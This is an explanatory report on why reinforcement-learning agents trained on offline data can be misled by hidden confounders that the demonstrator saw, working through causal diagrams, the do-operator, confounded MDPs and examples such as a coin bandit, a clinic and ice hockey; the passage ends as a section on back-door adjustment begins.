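# Interventional versus observational data in reinforcement learning: why an online agent cannot use features that the dataset's behaviour policy saw

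## What is the difference between watching actions and choosing them?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns to make decisions from the results of earlier decisions. Those decisions may be the program's own, or they may come from a record of someone else's, such as a hospital's doctors, a human driver, or an older robot with better sensors. Such records are plentiful, but many leave out something that the person or robot knew when acting and that also affected the outcome. The record then shows how well each action went for someone with that knowledge, and a program without it can take the same action and get a very different result. Recording more decisions in the same way does not fix this problem, which statisticians call confounding. The underlying distinction between seeing an action happen and making it happen comes from causal inference, the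 study of how to learn the effects of actions from data.

### The basic terms of reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an *agent* that interacts with an *environment* step by step. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which describes the current situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. For a robot learning to hop, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action might be the forces its motors apply, and the reward might be the distance it has just covered. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A policy may involve chance, so it is usually written as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

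Because an action can pay off late, the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, to the return. The *value* of a policy is its average return, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest value.

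Most of the theory assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent sees the whole state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The simplest problems, called *bandits* after the slot machine, have no state to carry over from one decision to the next. A gambler faces several arms with unknown payouts and has to find the best one.

A run through a Markov decision process has a probability that splits neatly into parts. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a product:

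P(run) = d(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here d gives the probability of the starting state and T the probability of each next state. The π factors belong to the agent and the T factors to the environment, so changing the agent changes the π factors but not the T factors. One agent can learn from another's experience because what an action leads to in a given state does not depend on who took it, provided that s contains everything relevant. Confounding is one way this condition can fail.

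### Online, off-policy and offline data

The *behaviour policy* is the rule used to choose the actions in a dataset, and the *demonstrator* is whoever followed that rule. Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways the behaviour policy can relate to the policy being trained.

In online learning, the agent acts with its current policy, uses the results to improve the policy, and acts again. In the classic off-policy setup, the agent also stores its experience in a *replay buffer*, and the newest version of the policy trains on all the steps collected by earlier versions. In offline learning, training uses only a fixed dataset produced by some behaviour policy, perhaps an unknown one, and the new policy acts in the environment only after training ends. Offline learning is attractive because trial and error is expensive with robots and dangerous with cars or patients, while logs of past driving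 and treatment already exist.

The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" only for learning from a fixed dataset alone, because "off-policy" and "batch" are both ambiguous. It notes that "off-policy" covers learning from data from any policy, but that off-policy methods often keep collecting data online.

The ambiguity of "off-policy" matters for confounding because off-policy data can be the agent's own. Last week's version of a policy chose differently from today's, but it used the same sensors. Schulte and Poupart (2024) draw this distinction in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. In online learning, with or without a replay buffer, the policies that generated the data used the same observations as the policy being trained. An offline dataset may also meet this condition, or it may come from a demonstrator who observed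 more. Neither "off-policy" nor "offline" by itself means that the data are confounded, so one has to consider what the demonstrator could see.

Confounding is also different from poor coverage, the problem that dominates the offline literature. If the behaviour policy almost never braked hard, the dataset contains little about hard braking, and estimates for it will be unreliable. Broader data fix that. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), an agent can learn to act nearly optimally from the data of a competent behaviour policy with good coverage if the Markov decision process has no hidden confounders, but standard off-policy methods may fail to reach the optimum if it does.

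### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

A *causal diagram* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first is a direct input to the second. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) derives it from a structural causal model, which contains the function that produces each variable from its inputs and the probabilities of the background factors. The diagram is useful in practice because it omits the functions, and people often know what influences what without knowing by how much.

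Let X be the action and Y the reward. An arrow runs from X to Y because actions affect rewards. A *hidden confounder* U is a variable that the learner does not observe, with arrows into both X and Y. Many authors omit U from the diagram and join X and Y with a dashed double-headed arrow instead. Whether a variable is hidden depends on the learner. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a robot that cannot determine its exact location in a building, while other robots with more accurate sensors know their locations almost perfectly. Location is part of the state for those other robots, but it is a hidden variable for the robot that has to learn from their logs.

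Watching actions gives the conditional probability P(Y|X=x), the distribution of the reward Y over the cases in which the action happened to be x. Choosing them gives the interventional probability P(Y|do(X=x)), the distribution of Y when the action is set to x in every case, whatever it would otherwise have been. The do notation is Judea Pearl's, and his *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) surveys the methods that use it. Schulte and Poupart illustrate the difference with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are much more likely to be ill than people who do not, so P(ill|visit) is high. Making somebody visit a doctor does not make that person ill, so P(ill|do(visit)) is the share of ill people in the population.

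The formal meaning of do is a change to the diagram: delete every arrow that points into X, set X to x, and leave everything else alone. In the three-variable case, the full distribution before the change is

P(u, x, y) = P(u) × P(x|u) × P(y|x,u)

The middle factor is the behaviour policy, which responds to U. The intervention strikes it out:

P(u, y|do(X=x)) = P(u) × P(y|x,u)

One can also replace the middle factor instead of deleting it. The notation do(π) means that a new policy π replaces the behaviour policy, while the mechanisms that produce U and Y stay the same. The *observational distribution* gives the probabilities under the behaviour policy, and the *interventional distribution* gives them after π has replaced it. An offline dataset is a sample from the observational distribution, but the agent will face the interventional distribution when it acts.

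Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, put the two side by side in a way that shows where they part. Without the observed context that their version also includes, the formulas are

P(y|X=x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) × P(u|x)

P(y|do(X=x)) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) × P(u)

Both formulas average the probability of reward y given an action and a value of U, and they differ only in how they weight the values of U. The demonstrator's choice depended on U, so seeing action x is evidence about U, and the observational formula weights each u by its frequency among the cases where x occurred, P(u|x). Imposing x gives no evidence about U, so the interventional formula weights each u by its overall frequency, P(u). If the demonstrator ignored U, then P(u|x) = P(u) and the two formulas agree.

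### The coin example

The smallest case that shows the whole problem is a bandit with two actions, 0 and 1. Before each round, a fair coin U lands on 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the action equals U and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator sees the coin but is a little careless, and matches it 90% of the time. Over many rounds, the results are as follows.

| Coin U | Action X | Reward Y | Share of rounds |
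|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |

The offline dataset has columns for X and Y but not for U. Action 1 makes up half of all rounds, and the reward was 1 in 45 out of every 50 of them, so the estimate is P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9. Action 0 gives the same figure, so both actions appear excellent.

Now suppose an agent that cannot see the coin plays action 1 every time. The coin lands on 1 in half the rounds, so the agent earns P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5. Always playing 0 also earns 0.5. Mixing the two actions does not help, because an agent that plays 1 with probability q earns 0.5q + 0.5(1−q) = 0.5 for every q.

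The figure of 0.9 is accurate for the demonstrator, and a million times as many rounds would only make it more precise. Coverage is also perfect, since each action fills half of the dataset. The formulas above use different weights because the coin landed on 1 in 90% of the rounds where the demonstrator played 1, but lands on 1 in only 50% of the rounds where the blind agent plays 1. The high reward came from the match between action and coin, but in a dataset that omits the coin, it appears to come from the action alone.

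In the coin example, the two actions work equally well both in the dataset and in reality, so the learner's bad forecast cannot lead it to a bad choice. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a hypothetical clinic where the learner also chooses the wrong action. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Treatment 0 is better, because a patient on it recovers if younger than 0.4, while a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if younger than 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4.

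Suppose Δ = 0.1 and privacy rules prevent the learner from seeing age. In the physicians' data, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients receive it. Of those on treatment 1, 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% recover, so the learner would pick treatment 1. But if everyone received the same treatment, treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients and treatment 1 only 30%, so the ranking from the data is wrong. The physicians could see age, yet their own recovery rate is 30%, and an agent that cannot see age could do better by prescribing treatment 0 to everyone.

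Real hospital records raise the same problem with higher stakes. When a physician and a patient's family decide to withdraw treatment and focus on keeping the patient comfortable, their reasons are often missing from the chart. Liao and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such records without proper adjustment may reproduce these withdrawals and give unsafe recommendations. Given only the charted measurements, the policy could recommend stopping treatment for another patient with similar measurements but much better prospects.

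### What the missing variable leaves open

In the coin example, an agent that lacks U would earn an average reward of 0.5, but this can't be determined from the recorded actions and rewards. A world with no hidden coin, in which either action is rewarded nine times in ten, would produce exactly the same dataset, and there the agent would average 0.9. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) addresses this problem for sequential decisions. The behaviour policy may depend on a part of the state that is missing from the dataset, and the goal is to find the best policy that uses only the observed state. In this setting, a hidden variable can distort the apparent next state as well as the apparent reward. The formal model is the confounded Markov decision process (CMDP).

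What the agent can achieve without U depends on the environment and the agent's sensors, not on the dataset. The agent can follow only an *executable* policy, one whose actions depend only on what the agent itself has observed and done. For the coin, the best such policy earns 0.5, while an agent that sees the coin could earn 1. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* gives a less artificial example in its version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The full state consists of 11 numbers, and the online agent sees all of them except the angle of the thigh joint. Without that number, soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, reached less than half the performance it reached with the full state.

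## How do the causal diagrams of the dataset and of the online agent differ?

Both diagrams come from the same model, the confounded Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds one thing to an ordinary Markov decision process: a hidden variable Uₕ, which the environment draws afresh at each step h. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, define a CMDP by what happens in one step while the demonstrator is acting:

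1. The environment draws Uₕ from a distribution P(U).
2. The demonstrator takes the action Xₕ = f_X(Sₕ, Uₕ).
3. The reward is Yₕ = f_Y(Sₕ, Xₕ, Uₕ).
4. The next state is Sₕ₊₁ = f_S(Sₕ, Xₕ, Uₕ).

The dataset contains the states, actions and rewards but none of the Uₕ. Li and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps, H, and let the three functions change from step to step. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* uses the same definition for tasks with no last step and keeps the functions constant.

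The three functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from Uₕ, which can have several parts. In the coin example, one part is the coin, and another determines whether the demonstrator picks the wrong side by mistake, which happens 10% of the time. The coin is a confounder because it enters both f_X and f_Y. The mistake isn't one, since it enters only f_X. If the parts of Uₕ that enter f_X are independent of those that enter f_Y and f_S, the dataset satisfies the assumption of *no unobserved confounding* (NUC), and the learner can treat the CMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process.

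### The two diagrams, arrow by arrow

The arrows follow the inputs of the three functions. Within one step, the diagrams compare as follows.

| Arrow | Diagram of the dataset | Diagram of the online agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ → Xₕ | demonstrator's rule f_X | agent's policy π |
| Sₕ → Yₕ and Xₕ → Yₕ | reward function f_Y | the same |
| Sₕ → Sₕ₊₁ and Xₕ → Sₕ₊₁ | next-state function f_S | the same |
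| Xₕ ↔ Yₕ | present | absent |
| Xₕ ↔ Sₕ₊₁ | present | absent |

The two-headed arrow Xₕ ↔ Yₕ again stands for a hidden common cause, here Xₕ ← Uₕ → Yₕ. It doesn't mean that the reward influences the action, which is impossible because the reward comes later.

The online agent follows a policy π(x|s), and the intervention do(π) replaces f_X with this policy. Uₕ is no longer an input to the action, so both two-headed arrows disappear, but Uₕ still influences the reward and the next state exactly as before. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a driver who brakes because the road is icy when the car's sensors do not detect ice. An agent that drives by those sensors will brake without regard to ice, and the ice can still cause an accident.

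### From one distribution to the other

The diagrams show which influences exist, and the formulas show what the difference does to the data. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For a hidden variable with separate values, the probability of a run under the behaviour policy is

P(run) = P(s₁) × ∏ₕ Σᵤ P(u) × 1[xₕ = f_X(sₕ,u)] × 1[yₕ = f_Y(sₕ,xₕ,u)] × 1[sₕ₊₁ = f_S(sₕ,xₕ,u)]

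∏ₕ denotes a product over the steps. At each step, the sum adds the probabilities of the values of u that would have produced the recorded action, reward and next state together.

To get the distribution that the online agent faces, delete the factor for the action, 1[xₕ = f_X(sₕ,u)], and write π(xₕ|sₕ) in its place. The agent cannot see u, so π(xₕ|sₕ) is the same in every term of the sum and can move out in front:

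P(run|do(π)) = P(s₁) × ∏ₕ π(xₕ|sₕ) × Σᵤ P(u) × 1[yₕ = f_Y(sₕ,xₕ,u)] × 1[sₕ₊₁ = f_S(sₕ,xₕ,u)]

The demonstrator's factor depends on u, so it cannot be moved outside the sum in this way. It removes from the sum every value of u at which the demonstrator would have acted differently, and the rewards and next states that go with those values are also missing from the data.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a hallway in small or big steps and is either stable or unstable. When the robot is unstable, Uₕ is the step size that would restore its balance, small or big with equal probability. If the robot's step matches Uₕ, the robot moves forward, earns 1 and becomes stable. Otherwise, it stays where it is, earns −1 and remains unstable.

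When unstable, a competent demonstrator always matches the step size to Uₕ. In that demonstrator's data, every small step from an unstable state earns 1, because the demonstrator takes a small step there only when Uₕ is small. Under do(π), where π always takes small steps, half of the steps from unstable states earn 1 and half earn −1. Li and colleagues also describe an incompetent demonstrator who always picks the wrong size, so every small step from an unstable state in that data earns −1. The environment is identical in all three cases, and an imposed small step from an unstable state earns 0 on average.

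The difference between the diagrams changes what a learner can take from the data. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the factors that the environment contributes to the probability of a run do not depend on who acts. The observational distribution of a CMDP can also be split, into P(xₕ|sₕ) and P(yₕ,sₕ₊₁|sₕ,xₕ), but the second factor depends on the demonstrator as well as the environment.

In both observational and interventional data, the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that this property, the Markov property, cannot be used to tell the two kinds of data apart. To do that, a learner needs to know how the data was generated.

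### When reward and next state share a cause

Li and colleagues simplify the online formula further. They split the remaining sum into a transition term and a reward term and multiply the two:

T(s′|s,x) = Σᵤ P(u) × 1[s′ = f_S(s,x,u)]

R(y|s,x) = Σᵤ P(u) × 1[y = f_Y(s,x,u)]

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* also writes the joint distribution of the reward and the next state as a product of two separate distributions. This product is exact only if the reward and the next state are independent given the current state and action. They generally are not when the same part of Uₕ enters both f_Y and f_S. A complete online diagram would then keep a two-headed arrow between the reward Yₕ and the next state Sₕ₊₁, because do(π) removes only the influence of Uₕ on the action. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) avoids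 the problem by keeping the reward and the next state in one joint distribution.

The unstable robot has this kind of dependence. When it takes a small step while unstable, it either earns 1 and becomes stable or earns −1 and stays unstable. The product form assigns probability 1/4 to earning 1 and staying unstable, which never happens. Suppose the robot starts unstable, far from the goal, and takes two small steps. A small step from a stable state always earns 1, so the total reward has the following distribution.

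| Total reward | True probability | Probability from the product form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| −2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two formulas give the same average return for any number of steps. The expected return is the sum of the expected rewards at each step, and each expected reward depends only on how often the agent is in each state and what it does there. If the policy depends only on the current state, those frequencies follow from T and π alone, so it makes no difference whether a high reward tends to come with a good next state. A policy that also depended on past rewards could have a different average return under the two formulas, but in a CMDP it could not do better than the best policy that depends only on the current state.

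The product form can therefore be used to find the policy with the highest expected return. It would mislead someone who cared about bad outcomes, though, because here it gives the worst outcome half its true probability.

### The size of the gap

For a single state and action, the expected reward is an average of E[Y|s,x,u] over the hidden variable, with weights P(u|s,x) in the dataset and P(u|s) under do(x). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the confounding gap:

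E[Y|s,x] − E[Y|s,do(x)] = Σᵤ [P(u|s,x) − P(u|s)] × E[Y|s,x,u]

For action 1 in the coin example, the gap is (0.9 − 0.5) × 1 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 0 = 0.4, the difference between the average reward of 0.9 in the dataset and the 0.5 that a blind agent earns.

Wang and colleagues explain the sign of the gap by rewriting the observational probabilities. They weight each value u of the confounder by how likely the demonstrator was to take the action at that value, since P(u|s,x) equals P(u|s) multiplied by P(x|s,u)/P(x|s). The gap is therefore positive when the demonstrator tends to take the action at values of u where it works well, as the competent robot does, and negative when the demonstrator tends to take it where it works badly. For a small step from an unstable state, the gaps are +1 and −1.

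*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a positive gap in the video game Pong. The demonstrator sees the whole screen and tends to hit the ball toward the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and can't return it. The learner's screen hides the opponent. In the recorded games, shots to the centre look better than they would be for a player who hit them without knowing where the opponent was.

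The gap is zero if U does not affect the action, because every bracket is then zero. It is also zero if U does not affect the result, because E[Y|s,x,u] is then the same for every u and can move out of the sum, leaving brackets that add up to 1 − 1 = 0. For example, if a demonstrator chose between two actions by tossing a coin that had no bearing on the reward, the record would be good evidence about both actions. Positive and negative terms can also cancel by coincidence, but a learner has no reason to count on that.

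A zero gap for the immediate reward is not enough, because U may still affect the next state. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) covers only confounders of this kind. In its medical example, the designer computes the reward from recorded vital signs, while an unrecorded genetic condition affects both the treatment and the patient's future state. The same formula applies with Y replaced by the value of the next state.

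*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a human driver who brakes on seeing someone waiting to cross. The pedestrian enters the camera's narrower view only after the driver brakes. A robot that learns from the camera's record may wrongly infer that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that it can avoid collisions by never braking.

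These errors spread backwards from later states to earlier ones, because reinforcement learning usually computes a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that this calculation needs P(s′|s,do(x)), and that the observational P(s′|s,x) gives biased values wherever the two differ. This is slightly too strong, because the bias disappears if the states with the wrong probabilities have equal values, or if the policy never takes that action.

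### Other ways to model the hidden variable

Wang and colleagues let the distribution of the confounder depend on the current state, so ice could be more likely on a mountain road than in a town. A CMDP that draws Uₕ from one fixed distribution can describe the same data, because its functions take the state as an input and can turn the same random draw into ice more often in one state than in another. P(u|s) does, however, reduce to P(u) in the version by Li and colleagues.

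Gasse and colleagues start from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent's observations only partly reveal the true state. A standard agent chooses actions based on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. A privileged demonstrator can also use the true state, so its diagram has one extra arrow, from the true state to the action. Gasse and colleagues combine both cases in a single diagram with a switch that turns this arrow on or off.

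Their smallest example has a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. If the demonstrator sees the light and always presses the right button, both buttons have a 100% success rate in the record. A colour-blind person would succeed 60% of the time with A and 40% of the time with B. The recorded rates are therefore too high for that person by 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and because these gaps differ, the record doesn't show that A is the better choice.

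The important difference from a CMDP is that the true state carries over from one step to the next. Kausik and colleagues call a confounder memoryless if the environment draws it anew at each step, possibly depending on the current observed state. Their example is an accident in the middle of a treatment. At the other extreme, a global confounder, such as a genetic condition, keeps the same value for the whole run. This report calls memoryless confounders fresh and global ones persistent.

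Persistence can cause a second problem, even when the demonstrator knows nothing about U. Suppose half of all patients always stay well on a drug, while the other half fall ill the first time they take it. Nobody falls ill without the drug. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart tosses a coin at each visit to decide whether to give the drug to a patient who is still well.

At the first visit, half of the treated patients stay well. Some patients who cannot tolerate the drug are then no longer well, so among those still well, the share who stay well after treatment rises to 2/3 at the second visit and 4/5 at the third. A learner that multiplies these figures predicts that 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or about 27%, of patients would stay well if everyone received the drug at all three visits. The true figure is 50%, because patients who tolerate the drug once tolerate it every time.

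The confounding gap is zero at every visit here because the doctor's coin flip is independent of the patient's tolerance. The prediction still fails because P(u|s), the share of tolerant patients among those who are well, depends on how the doctor treated earlier patients. A policy of always giving the drug would change this share. This cannot happen in a CMDP, because the environment draws Uₕ afresh regardless of the agent's earlier actions.

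Kausik and colleagues prove that such errors can be very large. They construct a process with a persistent hidden variable and a behaviour policy that ignores it. The policy they evaluate is never more than twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take any action, so the data cover it well. The evaluated policy's true value grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, H. However, fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that works backwards from the last step, gives an estimate that grows no faster than the logarithm of H, even with infinite data.

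A confounder that never changes during a run can also be easier to handle, because a long run contains repeated evidence about it. For these global confounders, Kausik and colleagues group the runs by how their states evolve, evaluate the policy in each group and average the results, weighted by group size. Their guarantee requires long runs and groups whose dynamics differ measurably.

Assuming fresh confounders at each step is partly a way to study confounding separately from the general difficulties of partial observation. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* adopts the assumption explicitly for this reason. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes, the assumption excludes confounders that influence later confounders.

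*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also assumes that confounders are "memoryless", arguing that estimates might otherwise have to be exponentially cautious. But its assumption mainly excludes confounders that past actions influence, and allows a fixed trait of each patient, such as socio-economic status. Kausik and colleagues would count such a trait as a confounder with memory, so results for "memoryless" confounders don't always cover the same cases.

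The experiments do not always match the assumption either. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* proves its results for a Uₕ drawn afresh at each step, but creates confounding by hiding joint angles and velocities from simulated robots. In statistical tests on Hopper, the one-legged robot, each hidden variable was related to both the demonstrator's action and the next visible state. That supports the two-headed arrow between action and next state, but the angle of Hopper's thigh is not drawn afresh, because its value at one step largely determines its value at the next.

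## What does an agent lose when it cannot observe a feature?

Choosing its own actions does not stop an agent from observing a feature. In the coin example, an agent that sees the coin can always play the side it shows, which earns 1 in every round. This policy is also an intervention, because it replaces the demonstrator's 90% rule. More generally, an agent that sees U can carry out do(π(x|s,u)), and its diagram then has an arrow from U to X, as the demonstrator's does. The online diagram of the CMDP lacks this arrow only because its agent follows a policy of the form π(x|s). Bareinboim and colleagues treat choosing which variables to observe as part of designing an intervention.

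The claim that an agent cannot use U is therefore an assumption about its sensors or the rules it works under. A robot may have a cheaper camera than the one that recorded the data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) add legal and ethical reasons in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. Their example is a clinical decision tool trained on records that include patients' socioeconomic circumstances, which the tool is not allowed to use with new patients because of the risk of discrimination.

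### Executable policies and action sufficiency

To define the policies that remain, Schulte and Poupart split the state into a part o that the agent observes and a part z that it does not. A policy is *executable* if, at every step t,

π(xₜ | zₜ, o₀…oₜ, x₀…xₜ₋₁) = π(xₜ | o₀…oₜ, x₀…xₜ₋₁)

Under this independence condition, the hidden part of the state does not help predict the agent's next action, given everything the agent has observed and done. The demonstrator's rule in the coin example fails the condition for a blind agent, because it plays 1 with probability 0.9 when the coin shows 1 and 0.1 when it shows 0. An agent satisfies the condition if it acts on the toss of its own separate coin, or on a guess about U that comes only from its past observations and actions.

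Schulte and Poupart use ice hockey as their running example. The player and the goalie are each healthy with probability 1/2. The player shoots if and only if healthy and close to the goal, and a shot scores if and only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is unhealthy. The player can carry out this policy, but a coach working from match records cannot, because the records give positions but not health.

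The corresponding condition on the causal diagram is *action sufficiency*, which holds when the learner observes every direct cause of the action. In the hockey example, closeness and the player's health are together action sufficient, but closeness alone is not. Neither the athlete nor the coach knows the goalie's health, but this doesn't affect action sufficiency because the goalie's health does not influence the decision to shoot.

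Schulte and Poupart prove that a set of observed variables is action sufficient exactly when the policy in the diagram is executable with those variables. If the learner observes every direct cause of the action, the hidden variables add no information about the action, so the policy is executable. Conversely, suppose the policy is executable but one direct cause is hidden. Given the observations, that cause would make no difference to the action, so its arrow would be redundant. Schulte and Poupart assume that the diagram has no redundant arrows, so this cannot happen.

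In a structural causal model, a random choice gets its randomness from a hidden input, so the strict definition would fail for any policy that involves chance. Schulte and Poupart therefore relax the definition for these models to allow a hidden cause that influences only the action. The demonstrator's occasional carelessness in the coin example is such a cause, so a learner who could see the coin but not the carelessness would still have an action-sufficient set.

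In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the journal version of their paper, Schulte and Poupart (2025) treat whether the learner can execute the behaviour policy as the deciding question. If it can, conditional probabilities in the data are also causal, for reasons the next section explains. If it cannot, the agent may face three different problems: it has fewer policies to choose from, it cannot follow the demonstrator's policy, and its data no longer measure the effects of actions.

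### The value of the feature

An agent that does not see U has to choose its action without regard to U. Let Q(s,u,x) be the average return after action x in state s when the hidden variable equals u. An agent that sees u can pick the best action for each value, while an agent that does not see it can only pick the action that is best on average. The difference is the value of knowing U at that step:

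E_u[max_x Q(s,u,x)] − max_x E_u[Q(s,u,x)]

The result is never negative, because an agent that sees U can ignore it. For the coin, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the door with two buttons, where the better button works 60% of the time, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the hypothetical clinic, the value of knowing a patient's age is zero, because treatment 0 is at least as good as treatment 1 at every age.

The clinic example also shows that a feature's value is separate from whether it confounds the data. Knowing a patient's age doesn't help the prescriber, yet leaving age out of the data makes the worse treatment look better. Conversely, if the demonstrator in the coin example ignored the coin, the dataset would have no confounding, but seeing the coin would still be worth 0.5.

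In a longer task, Q includes later rewards, so the value of seeing U now depends on whether the agent will see it later. For example, the robot in the hallway must match a hidden step size whenever it is unstable. Suppose it starts unstable and takes two steps, choosing a small step whenever it is stable. If it sees the right step size both times, it earns 2. If it misses the information only at the first step, it averages 0 on that step and then earns 1 whether or not it has become stable, so it loses 1 in total. If it never sees the right size, it averages 0.5 over the two steps, a loss of 1.5. The loss is 0.5 larger because a robot that guesses wrong at the first step is still unstable and has to guess again.

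Kim and colleagues measure the loss over a whole task as J(π*) − J(π*_X), where J is the average discounted return, π* is the best policy that uses all the recorded variables, and π*_X is the best policy that uses only those available later. They prove that, under conditions on the data and the estimates, their learned policy falls short of π* by at most this loss plus an estimation error that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs. With a hundred times as many runs, the bound on the estimation error would fall to about a tenth of its size, but the loss would stay the same.

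### What remains of the demonstrator's policy

An agent without U cannot execute the behaviour policy π_b(x|s,u) if that policy depends on U. It can execute the average of that policy over the hidden variable:

μ(x|s) = Σᵤ P(u|s) × π_b(x|s,u)

A learner obtains the same μ by counting how often each action occurs in each state of a dataset that omits U. In the coin example, μ(1) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. This policy chooses each action half the time, so its average reward is 0.5, compared with the demonstrator's 0.9. An agent that cannot observe U could not do better here, but in general the averaged policy can be worse than other policies the agent can execute.

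This happens in hockey. Suppose that the player is close to the goal, that a shot always ends the attack, and that an attack without a shot continues half the time. The athlete shoots at once when healthy and scores half of those shots, but never shoots when injured, so the average is 1/4 of a goal per attack. The averaged policy shoots with probability 1/2 whenever the player is close. If r is the average number of goals from a shot, then the value V of this policy satisfies

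V = ½ × r + ½ × ½ × V

so V = ⅔r. A shot taken without regard to health scores with probability 1/4, which gives V = 1/6. Always shooting would give 1/4, the same as the athlete's own policy, since an injured player who holds back would not have scored anyway. Knowing the player's health is therefore worth nothing here, and the drop from 1/4 to 1/6 comes entirely from averaging the athlete's policy. What happens when an agent copies a better-informed demonstrator is the subject of a later section.

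The match records make the averaged policy look better than it is. Every recorded shot came from a healthy player, so half of them scored, and a learner without health data would set r to 1/2. It would then predict a value of 1/3 for this policy, which is twice the true value and higher than what the athletes themselves achieve.

In an invented example from Schulte and Poupart's slides for *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, a coach notices that a rival team scores on 50% of its shots from close to the goal. He orders his own players to shoot whenever they get close, sees them score only 25% of the time, and concludes that they must be worse than the rivals. But the rivals shoot only when they are healthy, while he told his players to shoot regardless of their health. The two rates would differ by the same amount even if the teams were equally good.

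### Recorded or not, available or not

Schulte and Poupart compare the demonstrator's observations with a single set of observations for the learner. But an agent that learns from a dataset and then acts with its own sensors has two sets, which may differ. What it can learn from the dataset depends on which variables the dataset contains, and what it can do depends on its sensors. A feature U that the demonstrator used may or may not be in the dataset, and the agent may or may not be able to sense it, so there are four cases.

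| | Available to the online agent | Not available to the online agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | Go: the position on the board | Child welfare: what a caller said to a hotline |
| Not recorded in the dataset | Driving: tail lights that drone footage omits | Hockey: the player's health |

Schulte and Poupart's example of a feature that is both recorded and available comes from the first stage of training AlphaGo, when the Go-playing program learned from games between masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program saw the same board as the masters. However, a master may also know the opponent's habits and choose moves to exploit them. Those habits would be a hidden confounder if the game records did not identify the opponent. In the coin example, the coin is both recorded and available if the dataset has a column for it and the agent sees it too. The learner can then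 find out that matching the coin always earns 1 and do better than the careless demonstrator.

In the driving case, drivers brake partly because the tail lights of the car ahead come on. Drone footage shows the positions of the cars but not these lights. A car that learns from the footage and then drives with its own forward camera can see the lights, so it can execute the drivers' policy and has no fewer policies to choose from. The footage is still confounded, because two moments with the same car positions, one with braking and one without, may differ in whether the tail lights were on. The car also cannot learn from the footage to brake for tail lights, so it has to learn this from its own driving or another source.

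The hotline example comes from *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020). Staff use the call and administrative records to decide which allegations of child abuse to investigate. Each call is recorded, but the case software cannot run a speech model fast enough to use the recording while the staff member is deciding. Coston and colleagues call such a feature a *runtime confounder*. Another example is race, which may have influenced past decisions but which the law may prohibit as a model input. They also describe a university that wants an interpretable model, so it leaves out notes from student-advisor meetings.

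If a feature is neither recorded nor available, all three problems can occur together. The hockey coach who works from match records and the blind agent in the original coin example are both in this position.

### Back-door adjustment

When U is recorded but not available online, the learner can use it to correct the data even though the agent will never see it. The derivation starts by splitting the effect of an imposed action according to the value of U:

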